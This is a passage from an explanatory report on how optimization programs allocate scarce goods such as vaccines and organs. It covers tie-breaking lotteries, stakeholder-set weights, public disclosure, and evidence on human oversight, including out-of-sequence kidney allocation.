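An optimizer normally returns a single plan, which can hide others that score nearly as well. Modeling to generate alternatives is a way to find them. The analyst solves the problem once and notes the best score, then requires every new plan to come within, say, 5 percent of that score and searches for the one that differs most from those already found.

The agency's best total is 110 doses, so a plan within 5 percent must deliver at least 105. The village could get as many as 15 doses, with 90 for the city, or as few as 5, with 100 for the city. A solver that stops at any plan within 5 percent of the best might return either plan.

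A large problem can have more near-equal plans than anyone could read. An analyst can summarize them by computing the least and the most that each group could receive within the tolerance. A narrow range means that the group's loss follows from the objective and the constraints. If the range is wide, the solver's settings may have determined the group's share.

When plans tie exactly, even more of the choice depends on the software. If doses come in boxes of 20, sending the village one box or none gives the same total of 100, so the objective doesn't favor either plan.

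*Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) shows how commercial solvers deal with a tie. In its example, a school has three places and five applicants, two of them twins who will come only together. The school can admit the three other children, or the twins and any one of the three. All four plans are equally good. The researchers tried two leading solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, with their default settings. Both always chose the three other children, whatever order the researchers entered the variables in, so the twins would never get in and nobody could give them a reason.

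### Lotteries for kidney exchange

Ties like this are common in kidney exchange, which helps patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. A program looks for swaps in which each patient receives a kidney from someone else's donor, and it usually maximizes the number of transplants. Suppose the first patient-donor pair can swap with either the second or the third, but the second and third cannot swap with each other. Either swap produces two transplants. The first patient gets a kidney either way, and how the solver breaks the tie determines whether the second or the third patient gets the other one.

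Tossing a coin would give the second and third patients an equal chance without reducing the number of transplants. In 2005 the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues proposed a lottery for two-way swaps that makes patients' chances as equal as possible. Other researchers later extended the idea to longer chains of swaps.

If the school held a lottery with equal odds for each of its four plans, the twins would have a 75 percent chance and each of the other children 50 percent, because the twins appear in three of the plans. To give every child a 60 percent chance, the school would have to choose the plan without the twins 40 percent of the time and each of the other three plans 20 percent of the time.

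Equal chances are not always possible. In another of the researchers' examples, the best plans serve either the first person alone, the second and third, or the second and fourth. Choosing each plan a third of the time gives the second person a two-thirds chance of being served and everyone else a one-third chance, and no lottery could raise the lowest chance further.

Listing every best plan can take too long in a large problem, so Demeulemeester and colleagues developed methods that avoid it. One method puts the claimants' names in random order, then takes each name in turn and rules out the best plans that exclude that person, unless that would leave no plans. If the twins are entered as one name, they have a 50 percent chance and the other children 67 percent. In tests on kidney exchange and a scheduling problem, methods that directly maximize the lowest chance, or the product of everyone's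 chances, produced fairer results. Random order still did reasonably well, took about as long as finding a single plan, and is the easiest method to explain to a patient.

A programmer can accidentally undermine any of these lotteries. Shortcuts that make a solver faster often discard plans that are no better than others. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn that this can remove equally good plans from the draw and so deny some people a chance of being chosen.

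Their lotteries also start from the assumption that the decision-maker considers all the tied plans equally desirable. A patient who appears in none of those plans has no chance of being selected. Including slightly worse plans can help such patients, but it lowers the total benefit. *Fair Prophets* (2026) gives an example that amounts to one item and two people, who would get benefits of 1 and 2 from it. The largest-total rule always gives the item to the second person. A lottery that favors the first person by two to one gives each an expected benefit of two-thirds, but it lowers the expected total by a third, from 2 to 1.33. Breaking a true tie by lottery doesn't lower the total, so an agency should say which kind of lottery it is running.

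### Working backwards from a past plan

Sometimes nobody remembers why an agency divides its stock as it does. Bertsimas and colleagues observe that organizations often design their objectives ad hoc. Inverse optimization starts with a past decision and searches for an objective that would have produced it.

Under alpha-fairness, the ratio of city to village doses is 2^(1/α), so an analyst who knows the ratio can solve for α:

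α = log 2 / log(*x*/*y*).

If the agency delivered 80 doses to the city and 20 to the village, the ratio is 4 and α is 0.5. But the agency may not have used alpha-fairness, since two other objectives lead to the same plan. One maximizes total doses while guaranteeing the village 20. The other sets an equity threshold of 60, so any city lead beyond 60 doses adds nothing to the score. All three objectives produce the same plan when 120 hours are available, but their plans differ at 90 hours.

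| Objective that fits 80 and 20 | City doses with 90 hours | Village doses with 90 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-fairness, α = 0.5 | 60 | 15 |
| Largest total, with 20 guaranteed to the village | 50 | 20 |
| Equity threshold of 60 | 70 | 10 |

A record from a leaner week could therefore rule out at least two of them. A plan of 100 and 10 reveals much less. It fits any α below about 0.3 and any village weight below 2, so it shows only that the agency did not strongly favor the village.

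The inferred α also depends on how long the analyst thinks each dose takes. Suppose the records show that 60 doses reached the city and 20 reached the village. If a village dose takes two hours, the formula gives an α of 0.63, and the analyst might notice that 20 hours are unaccounted for. If rain had raised the time to three hours, α would be 1. An analyst who still assumed two hours would wrongly attribute the effect of the rain to a preference for the city.

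The SAP user had a similar puzzle, having expected one category of demand to get 500 units and the other 200, when the actual split was 450 and 250. The penalties of 80,000 and 82,000 could not explain this split, but the fair-share setting could. Working backwards is most useful for this kind of check, where the question is whether decisions fit a stated rule. It gives weaker evidence of what an agency values, because staff may have had reasons that no formula contains.

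### Changing one fact about a person

A patient or family usually wants to know about one case. An individual test changes only one fact about a claimant and compares the results. In the vaccine example, if each place draws names by lottery, moving a villager to the city raises that person's chance of a dose from 10 to 100 percent under the largest-total plan and from 30 to about 60 percent under proportional fairness. Under max-min, the chance hardly changes.

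Changing the villager's age has no effect under any of the three plans. Yet the incidence table showed older people getting far fewer doses than younger ones under the largest-total plan, because more of them live in the village. An overseer therefore needs both the individual test and the incidence table, because the test can show that a program doesn't use age even when age groups fare very differently.

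Anyone with a calculator can run the test on a score. The web app for the UK liver score let patients do this, and HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* directs hospitals to a calculator and guide for the US lung score. Under HRSA's published weights, changing a candidate's age from 17 to 19 removes 18.9 points, apart from any effect of age on the survival estimates. That is more than the 15 points a patient could gain from being very close to the donor.

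Losing 18.9 points may drop one patient behind dozens of others and leave another still in front, so a full test requires ranking the whole list again. For an optimizer, it requires solving the whole problem again.

Changing one fact can also create an impossible patient, such as one with kidney failure and perfect kidney tests, and a model's response to that patient means little. Hospitals can use a calculator to learn which entries raise a patient's score, which gives them an incentive to record borderline cases generously. This is a reason to audit the entries rather than keep the score secret, since secrecy would also keep patients from finding mistakes.

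### A one-page disclosure

An overseer rarely has time to run these calculations, but an agency could put the results on one page. The page below describes a plan that maximizes total doses while guaranteeing the village 30, with a lottery in each place. An error in the model would affect most of the entries, so someone other than the model's builder should check the data first.

| What the overseer needs to know | Entry for the vaccine plan | Method that supplies it |
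|---|---|---|
| What the program maximizes and what it treats as fixed | Total doses; 120 hours, two hours per village dose, at least 30 village doses | Reading the formula and settings |
| Who gets a dose | City 60 of 100, village 30 of 100; under 60s 60 of 120, older people 30 of 80 | Incidence table |
| Who would gain or lose under another objective | No guarantee: city +40, village −20. Max-min: city −20, village +10 | Reruns |
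| What the limits cost | One more guaranteed village dose takes two from the city; one more hour adds one city dose, up to 160 hours | Shadow prices, or reruns if doses come in boxes |
| How wide the choice was | From 10 village doses and a total of 110 to 60 village doses and a total of 60 | Pareto frontier |
| What plans within 5 percent of the best would do | City 52 to 60 doses, village 30 to 34 | Near-equal plans |
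| How the agency chooses among people with equal claims | It draws names in each place | Lottery record |
| Whether past decisions fit the stated rule | No: last month's 80 and 20 gave the village less than 30 | Inverse optimization |
| What would change one person's chances | Living in the city: from 30 to about 60 percent. Age: no effect | Individual tests |
| What happens if the data are wrong | If a village dose takes three hours, the city gets 30 doses instead of 60 | Rerun with new data |
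| Who approved the objective and the guarantee, when and why | Names, dates and reasons | No calculation; the agency's own records |

If the agency cannot fill in the last row, the guarantee of 30 is a hidden choice, even though every other figure on the page is correct.

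## Who should set the weights, and should they be public?

A disclosure page that names whoever approved the guarantee of 30 doses doesn't establish that they were the right people to decide. Experts, the people a plan affects, the general public and elected bodies all have some claim to set the weights. Researchers have tried to get usable weights from the first three groups, mostly by asking people to choose between options and then working out which weights would explain their choices.

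### Aid experts and their delivery plans

Most models of aid delivery use assumed weights. In *Assessing Trade-offs among Multiple Objectives for Humanitarian Aid Delivery Using Expert Preferences*, Gralla, Goentzel and Fine (2014) set out to measure them with a survey of 30 people. *Human and Modeling Approaches for Humanitarian Transportation Planning* (Gralla, 2012) describes the survey in detail. Eighteen respondents were running a training course for emergency logisticians and had an average of 11.7 years' experience. The other 12 were students in a humanitarian logistics master's program and averaged 8.3 years.

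Respondents imagined the first week after an earthquake in cold, mountainous country. Each described an ideal plan, then repeatedly chose one plan from a set of three. The plans differed in five features: the share of requested cargo delivered (40, 60 or 80 percent), the priority given to the most urgent goods, the priority given to the most urgent places, speed and cost. Conjoint analysis assigns a score to each level of each feature, so that the plan with the highest total should be the one the respondent picks. A feature's weight is the gap between its best and worst scores, divided by the sum of all five gaps.

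| Feature of the plan | Weight among course trainers | Weight among students |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of cargo delivered | 33% | 24% |
| Priority for urgent goods | 21% | 18% |
| Speed | 18% | 15% |
| Priority for urgent places | 17% | 21% |
| Cost | 10% | 21% |

An agency that wanted to follow expert opinion would still have to decide which experts to ask, because the trainers and students would sometimes choose different plans. Suppose one plan delivers 80 percent of the cargo for $3.5 million and an otherwise identical plan delivers 60 percent for $2 million. On the trainers' average scores, the larger plan wins 52 points to 29. On the students' scores, the cheaper plan wins 49 to −16. More of the students than the trainers came from small organizations, where $3.5 million was an extraordinary sum to spend on a week of logistics.

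Both groups preferred to send more to the most urgent places without leaving the others with nothing. They also preferred to send more of the most urgent goods without leaving out the rest, since a family with a tent but no sanitation may still die of disease. An optimizer that met every top-priority request before moving to the next priority level would therefore go against both groups' preferences.

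The survey's design also affected the weights. The trainers' average score for cost fell by only 4 points between $0.5 million and $2 million, then by 30 points between $2 million and $3.5 million. If Gralla had offered no plan above $2 million, cost would have seemed barely to matter. Some answers were also unreliable. When one question was repeated, 89 percent of the trainers gave the same answer, but only half of the students did, about what coin tosses would produce.

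Nobody surveyed the people who would receive the aid. Gralla argues that doing so during an emergency is practically impossible, and that experts may better understand risks such as poor sanitation. She also acknowledges that aid workers have other concerns, including the need to please donors. The study produced formulas for future planning models and did not change any deliveries.

### The public and kidney exchange

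Kidney exchanges often have several ways to arrange the same number of transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public how to break such ties. They first had 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, suggest what a kidney policy morally should and should not consider. The most common suggestions were age, health-related behavior and general health, although the instructions had given age as an example.

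Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had been light or heavy drinkers, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These traits make eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28. They earned a dollar each and took seven minutes on average, about 15 seconds a choice.

The researchers turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which chess players would recognize as a kind of rating system. If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that a participant will choose the first with probability

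*p*/(*p* + *q*).

The healthy 30-year-old light drinker scored 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, which predicts that about 81 percent of people would choose the first. That doesn't mean the first patient's life matters four times as much. A 70-year-old who was otherwise identical to the first patient scored 0.07. If these scores were used as weights, one 30-year-old would count as much as 14 people aged 70, a comparison that nobody in the survey had considered.

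Freedman and colleagues avoided this by using the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then looks for the highest-scoring plan with that many. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 percent of patients got a match whether or not the program used the scores. When it did, patients with the most popular profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the least popular. Most of the effect fell on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made almost no difference, so only the ranking mattered.

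Under a fixed ranking, the majority's preference decides every tie. In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) estimated how much opinions varied and had the program draw new weights at random whenever a patient and donor joined. A view held by a fifth of the public would then decide some ties. On average, the resulting matches ranked higher in the preferences the program had drawn, and the number of transplants did not fall.

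Neither version has been used to allocate real kidneys. Freedman and colleagues say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, and that experts should advise whoever sets the weights. The participants had to judge a patient with skin cancer in remission without knowing the prognosis.

### Giving the people affected a vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let participants help design an allocation rule for a service that transports donated food. Each participant built a computer model of their own views on how to trade equity against efficiency. The models then voted on where each donation should go, so the participants didn't have to meet every time food was donated.

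Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry, a school farther away or a distant shelter that has received nothing all month. The donors' and drivers' models both rank them in that order, and the recipients' model ranks them in reverse. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, the pantry wins with 4 points, ahead of the school with 3 and the shelter with 2. If the recipients' model gets three votes instead of one, the shelter wins with 6. Participants can replace an engineer's weights with their own, but someone still has to decide how many votes each group gets.

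According to *WeBuildAI*, participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process became fairer. That is a gain, but people can be happy with how a decision was made and still be wrong about its effects.

Few projects give participants this much power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers that called their approach participatory and found that most consulted people about particular settings instead of letting them make the main design decisions. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can even hinder distributive justice. For example, a parent can rank the schools on a form but can't use it to say that the city should improve the worst one.

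### Strategic answers

People affected by a plan know things that experts don't, but they also have a reason to exaggerate. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe study this tradeoff mathematically in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024). In their main example, participants report how much they value the goods, how much they mind having less than others and how much they mind having more. The program adds up everyone's benefits and subtracts their dislike of the inequality.

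In the vaccine example, let *b* be how much the city minds being ahead and *a* how much the village minds being behind. While the city has more doses, the program maximizes

*x* + *y* − (*a* + *b*)(*x* − *y*).

Moving an hour from the city to the village lowers the total by half a dose and narrows the gap by one and a half, so it raises the score only if *a* + *b* is more than one-third. If the city honestly reports 0.1 and the village 0.2, the plan stays at 100 doses for the city and 10 for the village. If the village claims 0.4 instead, the plan becomes 40 doses each. The village gains 30 doses by exaggerating, but the score calculated with the honest values falls from 83 to 80.

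If the village had really meant 0.4, the new plan would be an improvement by the participants' own standard. The total would fall by 30 doses, but the score that includes their dislike of inequality would rise from 65 to 80. Shirali and colleagues call the fall in the total the loss from participation and the rise in the score the gain. They prove that the loss, as a share of the total, grows at most in proportion to how much people dislike inequality, however many take part. One participant can still lose heavily, as the city does here when its doses fall by 60 percent, and the worst individual loss can be larger with more participants.

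Economists' standard remedy for strategic answers is to charge participants for the cost that their answers impose on everyone else. Participants then do best by answering honestly, but a health agency could hardly charge a village for its views on fairness. Shirali and colleagues also analyze a simpler payment rule with a cap on how much inequality aversion anyone may report. It limits how much participants can gain by misstating an item's value, but doesn't completely remove the incentive to do so. A cap of 0.2 would have stopped the village's false claim, but it would also have kept a village that honestly felt more strongly from saying so.

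### How stakeholders helped set the lung weights

The US lung score is the only case here in which such an exercise informed a working allocation rule. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) report that the national network ran several rounds of preference exercises with people from the lung transplant community. One method was the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare goals two at a time. If someone considers medical urgency twice as important as helping hard-to-match patients, and helping those patients twice as important as short journeys, the weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or about 57, 29 and 14 percent.

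These exercises gave 15 percent of the score to "candidate biology", which covers blood type, antibodies and height. They also set the share for children and past living donors. The lung committee wanted more analysis before it set the other weights, so the researchers simulated six versions. Three gave equal weight to survival on the waiting list and survival after the transplant, and the other three gave waiting-list survival twice as much weight.

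| Weight on placement efficiency | Deaths on the waiting list, equal weights | Deaths on the waiting list, double weight on surviving the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The old rules led to 435 deaths over the same two simulated years. The committee chose equal weights and 10 percent for efficiency, although doubling the weight on surviving the wait would have prevented another 29 deaths. Equal weights instead sent more transplants to patients likely to live longest afterwards. That choice is defensible, but it is a moral one, and the simulation could only estimate its consequences. Lease, the doctor who chaired the committee, adds in the slides *Changes in Lung Allocation* that a 10 percent weight on efficiency also led to the smallest differences in transplant rates among regions.

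Asking people how important each factor is can fail without them or the researchers noticing. Someone who agrees that blood type deserves five points will assume that patients can earn them, but under the original formula, type O patients got less than half a point.

Elected politicians also had a part in this, though they didn't choose the weights. According to Valapour and colleagues, the National Organ Transplant Act, which Congress passed in 1984, made equity and utility principles of the system. A federal regulation then set goals such as avoiding futile transplants and reducing the role of geography. Legislators are well placed to set such principles and goals, and to forbid the use of race or disability, because voters can remove them. They are also the people who can enlarge the budget. But they rarely have time to compare rating curves, and a law that fixed every weight would be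 slow to correct.

### A decade of argument over kidneys

David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. An early proposal would have ranked patients largely by how many years of life a transplant would add. At public meetings, patients and others objected that this would give more kidneys to younger patients and fewer to older ones. A later plan to match most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age ran into federal law against age discrimination.

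The rules that took effect in December 2014 were a compromise. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest went first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest, and waiting time still counted heavily in allocating the rest. The network also began to count waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of the day a patient joined the list. This helped patients whose doctors had referred them late, a group that was disproportionately Black.

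Participation therefore changed who got kidneys, and it produced rules that people with very different views could accept. But patients stayed under the old rules during the debate, and some would have done better under almost any of the proposals. Transplant professionals also had far more time and knowledge to contribute than patients did. Robinson warns that a public debate about a formula can distract from problems outside it, such as the obstacles that keep people from joining the waiting list.

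### Why a society might hide its choices

Calabresi and Bobbitt's *Tragic Choices* explains why governments might not want such a debate. A society may believe that life is priceless and that all lives have equal worth, yet still let people die because treatment costs too much. If it published its terms for doing so, it would admit to violating both beliefs, and people might then hold them less strongly. Societies therefore tend to choose methods that obscure what they are doing. A jury, for instance, can decide without giving reasons, and a medical criterion can conceal a social judgment. Eventually the public sees through the method, and the society tries another.

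The Seattle dialysis committee, whose members kept their names secret, fits Calabresi and Bobbitt's account well. They think concealment does harm, partly by damaging honesty. But their argument rests on more than officials' convenience, because a hospital that posted the price at which it would let a child die might change how its staff saw children.

Publishing the weights also raises two practical worries. The first is gaming, since hospitals and patients who know the weights can adjust what they report. How serious this is depends on the facts in the score. Age is hard to fake, but if an exchange announced that it favored light drinkers, patients would soon underreport their drinking. The second worry is paralysis, because every published weight gives somebody a reason to object. The kidney rules show how long the objections can last.

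### What openness makes possible

When people made these choices, they could conceal their reasons but at least knew them, as a jury does. But if a default or a rating curve determines the outcome, the officials in charge may not know about the choice either, and secrecy then protects mistakes as well as values.

Public weights let outsiders find mistakes. For example, Valapour and colleagues write that the preference exercises gave "patient access" 20 percent of the lung score, but their table gives 20 percent to children and another 5 percent to past living donors. That totals 25 percent, the figure on Lease's slides. Any reader can spot the discrepancy and ask about it. Outsiders can also find larger errors, such as the liver score's treatment of cancer, which critics could demonstrate because they could run the formula.

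The lung committee also offered a public dashboard before the new score began. According to Lease's slides, users could change the weights, see how the order of patients shifted and compare two candidates. Comparing two patients who differed only in blood type might have revealed the flaw in those points, but the flaw still reached real patients. Publication lets people find errors, but someone has to look for them, and an agency may need to pay for that work.

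Openness also matters when there is no error. A patient who loses a place because of a published weight can ask who chose it and argue for a different one. If the weight is secret, the patient can only ask for an exception, which favors people with persistent doctors or influential friends.

Secrecy is a weak defense against gaming for a similar reason. A large hospital that lists hundreds of patients can work out roughly what the score rewards, while a patient who sees one result cannot. Secrecy would therefore leave gaming to those with the most practice. Audits are a better defense, especially if the agency keeps their schedule secret. Public debate need not cause paralysis, because an agency can consult the public and still set a deadline for its decision. The kidney debate lasted so long partly because people really disagreed, and a secret decision would have ended it by excluding most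 of them.

### Losses that people refuse to price

Some people object to setting such weights at all. They would say that the death of a 70-year-old should not be given a value such as 0.07, and that asking the public for such numbers teaches people to think about one another in the wrong way. In their view, publishing the numbers would make this worse.

Economists usually reply that every plan implies an exchange rate, whether or not anyone calls it that. If the vaccine agency guarantees the village 30 doses, each of the last 20 means two fewer for the city. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers has not decided what the other was worth. The implied rate describes a plan's effect, and an agency can publish it without endorsing it as a valuation.

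Refusing to set a weight has consequences too. Freedman and colleagues never let a patient's profile outweigh an extra transplant, because they had not asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients. In one of their examples, the program can arrange either a two-way or a three-way exchange, and it must choose the three-way exchange no matter who is left out. This avoids deciding how much one patient is worth relative to another, but it also gives the number of transplants absolute priority. Many people would accept that rule and could defend it without claiming that anyone's life is worth a fraction of someone else's.

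The objection is most useful for deciding what a survey should ask. Freedman and colleagues' survey required participants to pick one patient in each of its 8,092 comparisons. Participants who believed that a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old had an equal claim could not say so, and the model counted their forced choices as preferences. A survey could include the answer "neither should come first". If enough people chose it, the agency would have public support for drawing lots.

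## Can human overseers correct an allocation?

Someone other than the person who sets the weights usually has to check what the program does with them. A board can approve the objective before the program runs. A manager can review a finished plan before the trucks leave, a nurse or dispatcher can override the result for one person, and an auditor can review months of results to see who got less than they needed.

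| Form of oversight | Information the overseer needs | Time it takes | Authority it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the objective | What the formula counts and omits, and who gains under the alternatives | Weeks or months, before the shortage | To change the formula, the guarantees or the budget |
| Reviewing a plan | Who goes short, and which other plans score almost as well | Minutes to days | To hold the plan back and order another run |
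| Overriding one case | Facts the program lacks, and who loses in exchange | Seconds to hours | To depart from the result and record why |
| Auditing outcomes | Complete records, including everyone whom staff passed over | Months or years | To demand the records and force a change |

None of these can replace the others. Suppose the vaccine agency delivers 60 doses to the city and 30 to the village, and a nurse adds a villager with failing lungs. Two people in the city then lose their doses. The nurse may be right, because she has information the program lacks. But she cannot change the guarantee of 30, and the board that set it will never hear about her patient. The one-page disclosure would help the board and the manager, but the nurse could not learn from it which two people in the city would lose their doses.

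Information also doesn't help an overseer who will not act on it. According to the chief residents, Stanford's leaders already knew their vaccine list was wrong.

### Whether people catch a program's mistakes

Many governments rely on a human reviewer as their main safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. He also worries that an ineffective reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look safe. He proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Even so, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly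 becoming the default safeguard in American government.

Experiments show that human reviewers can fail to correct wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. According to Walter (2023), participants in a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Walter would use human monitors only where they have been shown to prevent harm.

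Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a program gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those errors but also overturns 5 percent of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 10 errors but introduces 49 new ones.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, studied an auto parts retailer that let its merchants override a program's stocking decisions. The overrides cut profits by almost 6 percent overall, although they helped with newer products that had little sales history.

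The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, staff had the caller's account and the family's records. The merchants also did best where the program had the least information. People seem to help when they have relevant facts that the program lacks, and to do harm when they second-guess it using the same facts.

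An optimizer's plan is hard to review because no test can show whether a village should get 10 doses or 30, whereas a mammogram has a correct reading. A reviewer might notice that a road is closed, but would struggle to notice that the plan is unfair without seeing the alternatives.

### Why staff skip patients on the organ list

The largest record of people overriding an allocation comes from American organ transplants. When someone donates a kidney, a computer produces a match run, which ranks compatible patients mainly by waiting time, with extra priority for children, people who are hard to match and people nearby. A regional procurement organization is then supposed to offer the kidney to patients in that order, through their hospitals.

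Hospitals often decline a kidney they are offered, and it deteriorates on ice while staff work down the list. Staff can instead go straight to a hospital known for accepting imperfect kidneys, and that hospital may give the organ to any of its patients. The transplant network calls this allocation out of sequence. The hospitals that staff skip may never learn that the kidney was available.

Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 328 kidneys transplanted after staff skipped patients on the waiting list in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 percent of that year's kidney transplants from deceased donors. Staff also began skipping patients much earlier in the list. The first skipped patient was typically 466th in line in 2020 and 29th in 2024. Across all organs, staff skipped patients in 19 percent of transplants from deceased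 donors in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

Yu and colleagues point to two pressures on procurement organizations. Regulators had begun to hold them accountable for how many of the organs they recover are transplanted, and new rules in 2021 had made kidney offers more complicated. An unused kidney therefore counted against an organization, while skipping 400 people had few consequences for it.

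Staff who skip the list usually say they are saving an organ from waste. Suppose 80 of every 100 hard-to-place kidneys would be accepted if staff kept to the list, and 95 would be if they called a hospital that rarely refuses. Calling the hospital saves 15 kidneys, but it takes 80 others from people higher on the list and gives them to that hospital's patients. If 95 would have been accepted either way, calling the hospital saves none and takes all 95 from people higher on the list.

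### Who gains from an override

To find out which of these cases is closer to the truth, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney allocated in sequence and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same donor are usually of similar quality, so poor quality is an unlikely reason for allocating only one of them out of sequence.

| Recipients, 2020–2024 | Kidney given in sequence | Kidney given out of sequence |
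|---|---|---|
| Median place on the list | 9th | 462nd |
| Median time on dialysis, for those who had started | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Median time the kidney spent on ice | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |

The overrides moved kidneys towards people who had spent less time on dialysis and were more likely to have private insurance. A hospital that can choose any patient at short notice may pick someone healthy, well prepared and easy to reach, and such patients tend to be better off. The shift could therefore have happened without anyone at a procurement organization intending it. A committee that proposed a rule favoring these patients would have had to defend it in public.

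The kidneys given out of sequence also traveled farther, and in 2024 only 15 percent of them went to the hospital that had accepted the donor's first kidney. That is odd if the aim was to find a willing hospital quickly, though a hospital that has accepted one risky kidney may not want the other from the same donor. Recipients and their new kidneys survived about equally well in both groups, so the hospitals' freedom to choose did not produce measurably better results.

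The comparison probably overstates what the skipped patients lost. Even an orderly search would have placed the second kidney somewhat further down the list, and the national data do not record whether one kidney of a pair was damaged. The study also includes only kidneys that someone received, so it cannot show how many kidneys would otherwise have been discarded.

As overrides spread, the proportion of kidneys discarded nationally rose by 6.8 percent between 2020 and 2023, according to a JAMA Internal Medicine study described in Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). This does not prove that overrides save no kidneys, because a rise in hard-to-place kidneys could increase both discards and overrides.

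### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the US health secretary ordered the transplant network to write a plan for bringing its members back into compliance, according to the network's response (OPTN 2025). Procurement organizations could point to a federal regulation that allows departures from the list to avoid wasting an organ, but the health department rejected that defense. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* quotes the department's advice that the regulation gives this authority to transplant hospitals, not procurement organizations, and only for organs that would otherwise go to waste.

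The department launched a public dashboard of skipped patients in August 2025. HRSA, the agency that oversees the network, also paused work on new scores for other organs, set up a group to write better rules, and began producing compliance reports on all 55 procurement organizations, according to its *A Year in Review* (2026). Concern about skipped patients also led to the disputed vote that gave nearby lung patients more points.

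In HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, a fictional organization sends one hospital 6.4 percent of the organs it allocates out of sequence but only 2.7 percent of all its organs, which would give an auditor reason to ask about favoritism. The report also tracks unused organs, since a fall in overrides would be a poor result if more kidneys were discarded. But it leaves out organs that no hospital accepted, so it undercounts the waste that overrides are meant to prevent. HRSA keeps the real reports private to protect patients.

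Overrides seem to be falling. They made up 15.2 percent of allocations in June 2025, and in April 2026 OPTN's board heard that early data indicated a reduction since 2025. OPTN attributes this to closer oversight. If so, auditing changed how staff behaved before OPTN had finished any new rule. But in January 2026 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the health department still lacked detailed plans for fixing the weaknesses it had identified in organ allocation.

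It is hard to write a rule for which kidneys may be offered out of sequence. One proposal would have counted any kidney as hard to place if it had been on ice for more than six hours when a hospital accepted it. Staff could have made a good kidney eligible by waiting. According to a kidney committee summary from OPTN (2025), the network's data committee also warned that the system could not reliably record how long a kidney had been on ice when staff first offered it out of sequence, so nobody could have audited the rule.

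Poor records also limit what hospitals can learn. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, studied their own hospital in Wisconsin and had no standardized data on why the kidneys it received had been allocated out of sequence. Staff elsewhere often enter "other" as the reason and type a note. The network plans to require a documented justification whenever they do. It has also drafted a definition that would count an offer only if it is made through the network's system, with a time stamp and a named patient.

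The most promising idea is "concurrent acceptance", which would make many overrides unnecessary. Several hospitals would consider a hard-to-place kidney at the same time, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital agreed. This would be faster than asking hospitals in turn, which can take 20 hours if 20 hospitals each take an hour to answer, and it would not let staff or hospitals choose who benefits. The board discussed the idea in January 2026 (OPTN, 2026) and has extended a temporary exemption through December 31, 2026, partly so that the network can test such ideas.

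### Whether the EU's AI Act covers an optimizer

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law on automated decisions of this kind, but it applies only to "AI systems", which infer how to produce their results instead of just following rules that people wrote. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exempt only some mathematical optimization, and the limits of the exemption are unclear.

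The guidelines exclude systems that improve, speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods". Their examples are linear and logistic regression, which fit formulas to data and do not divide goods among people. However, one excluded system predicts demand for satellite communications and rations power and bandwidth to match. The guidelines also exclude software that follows only fixed, human-written rules. Yet they list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make software an AI system.

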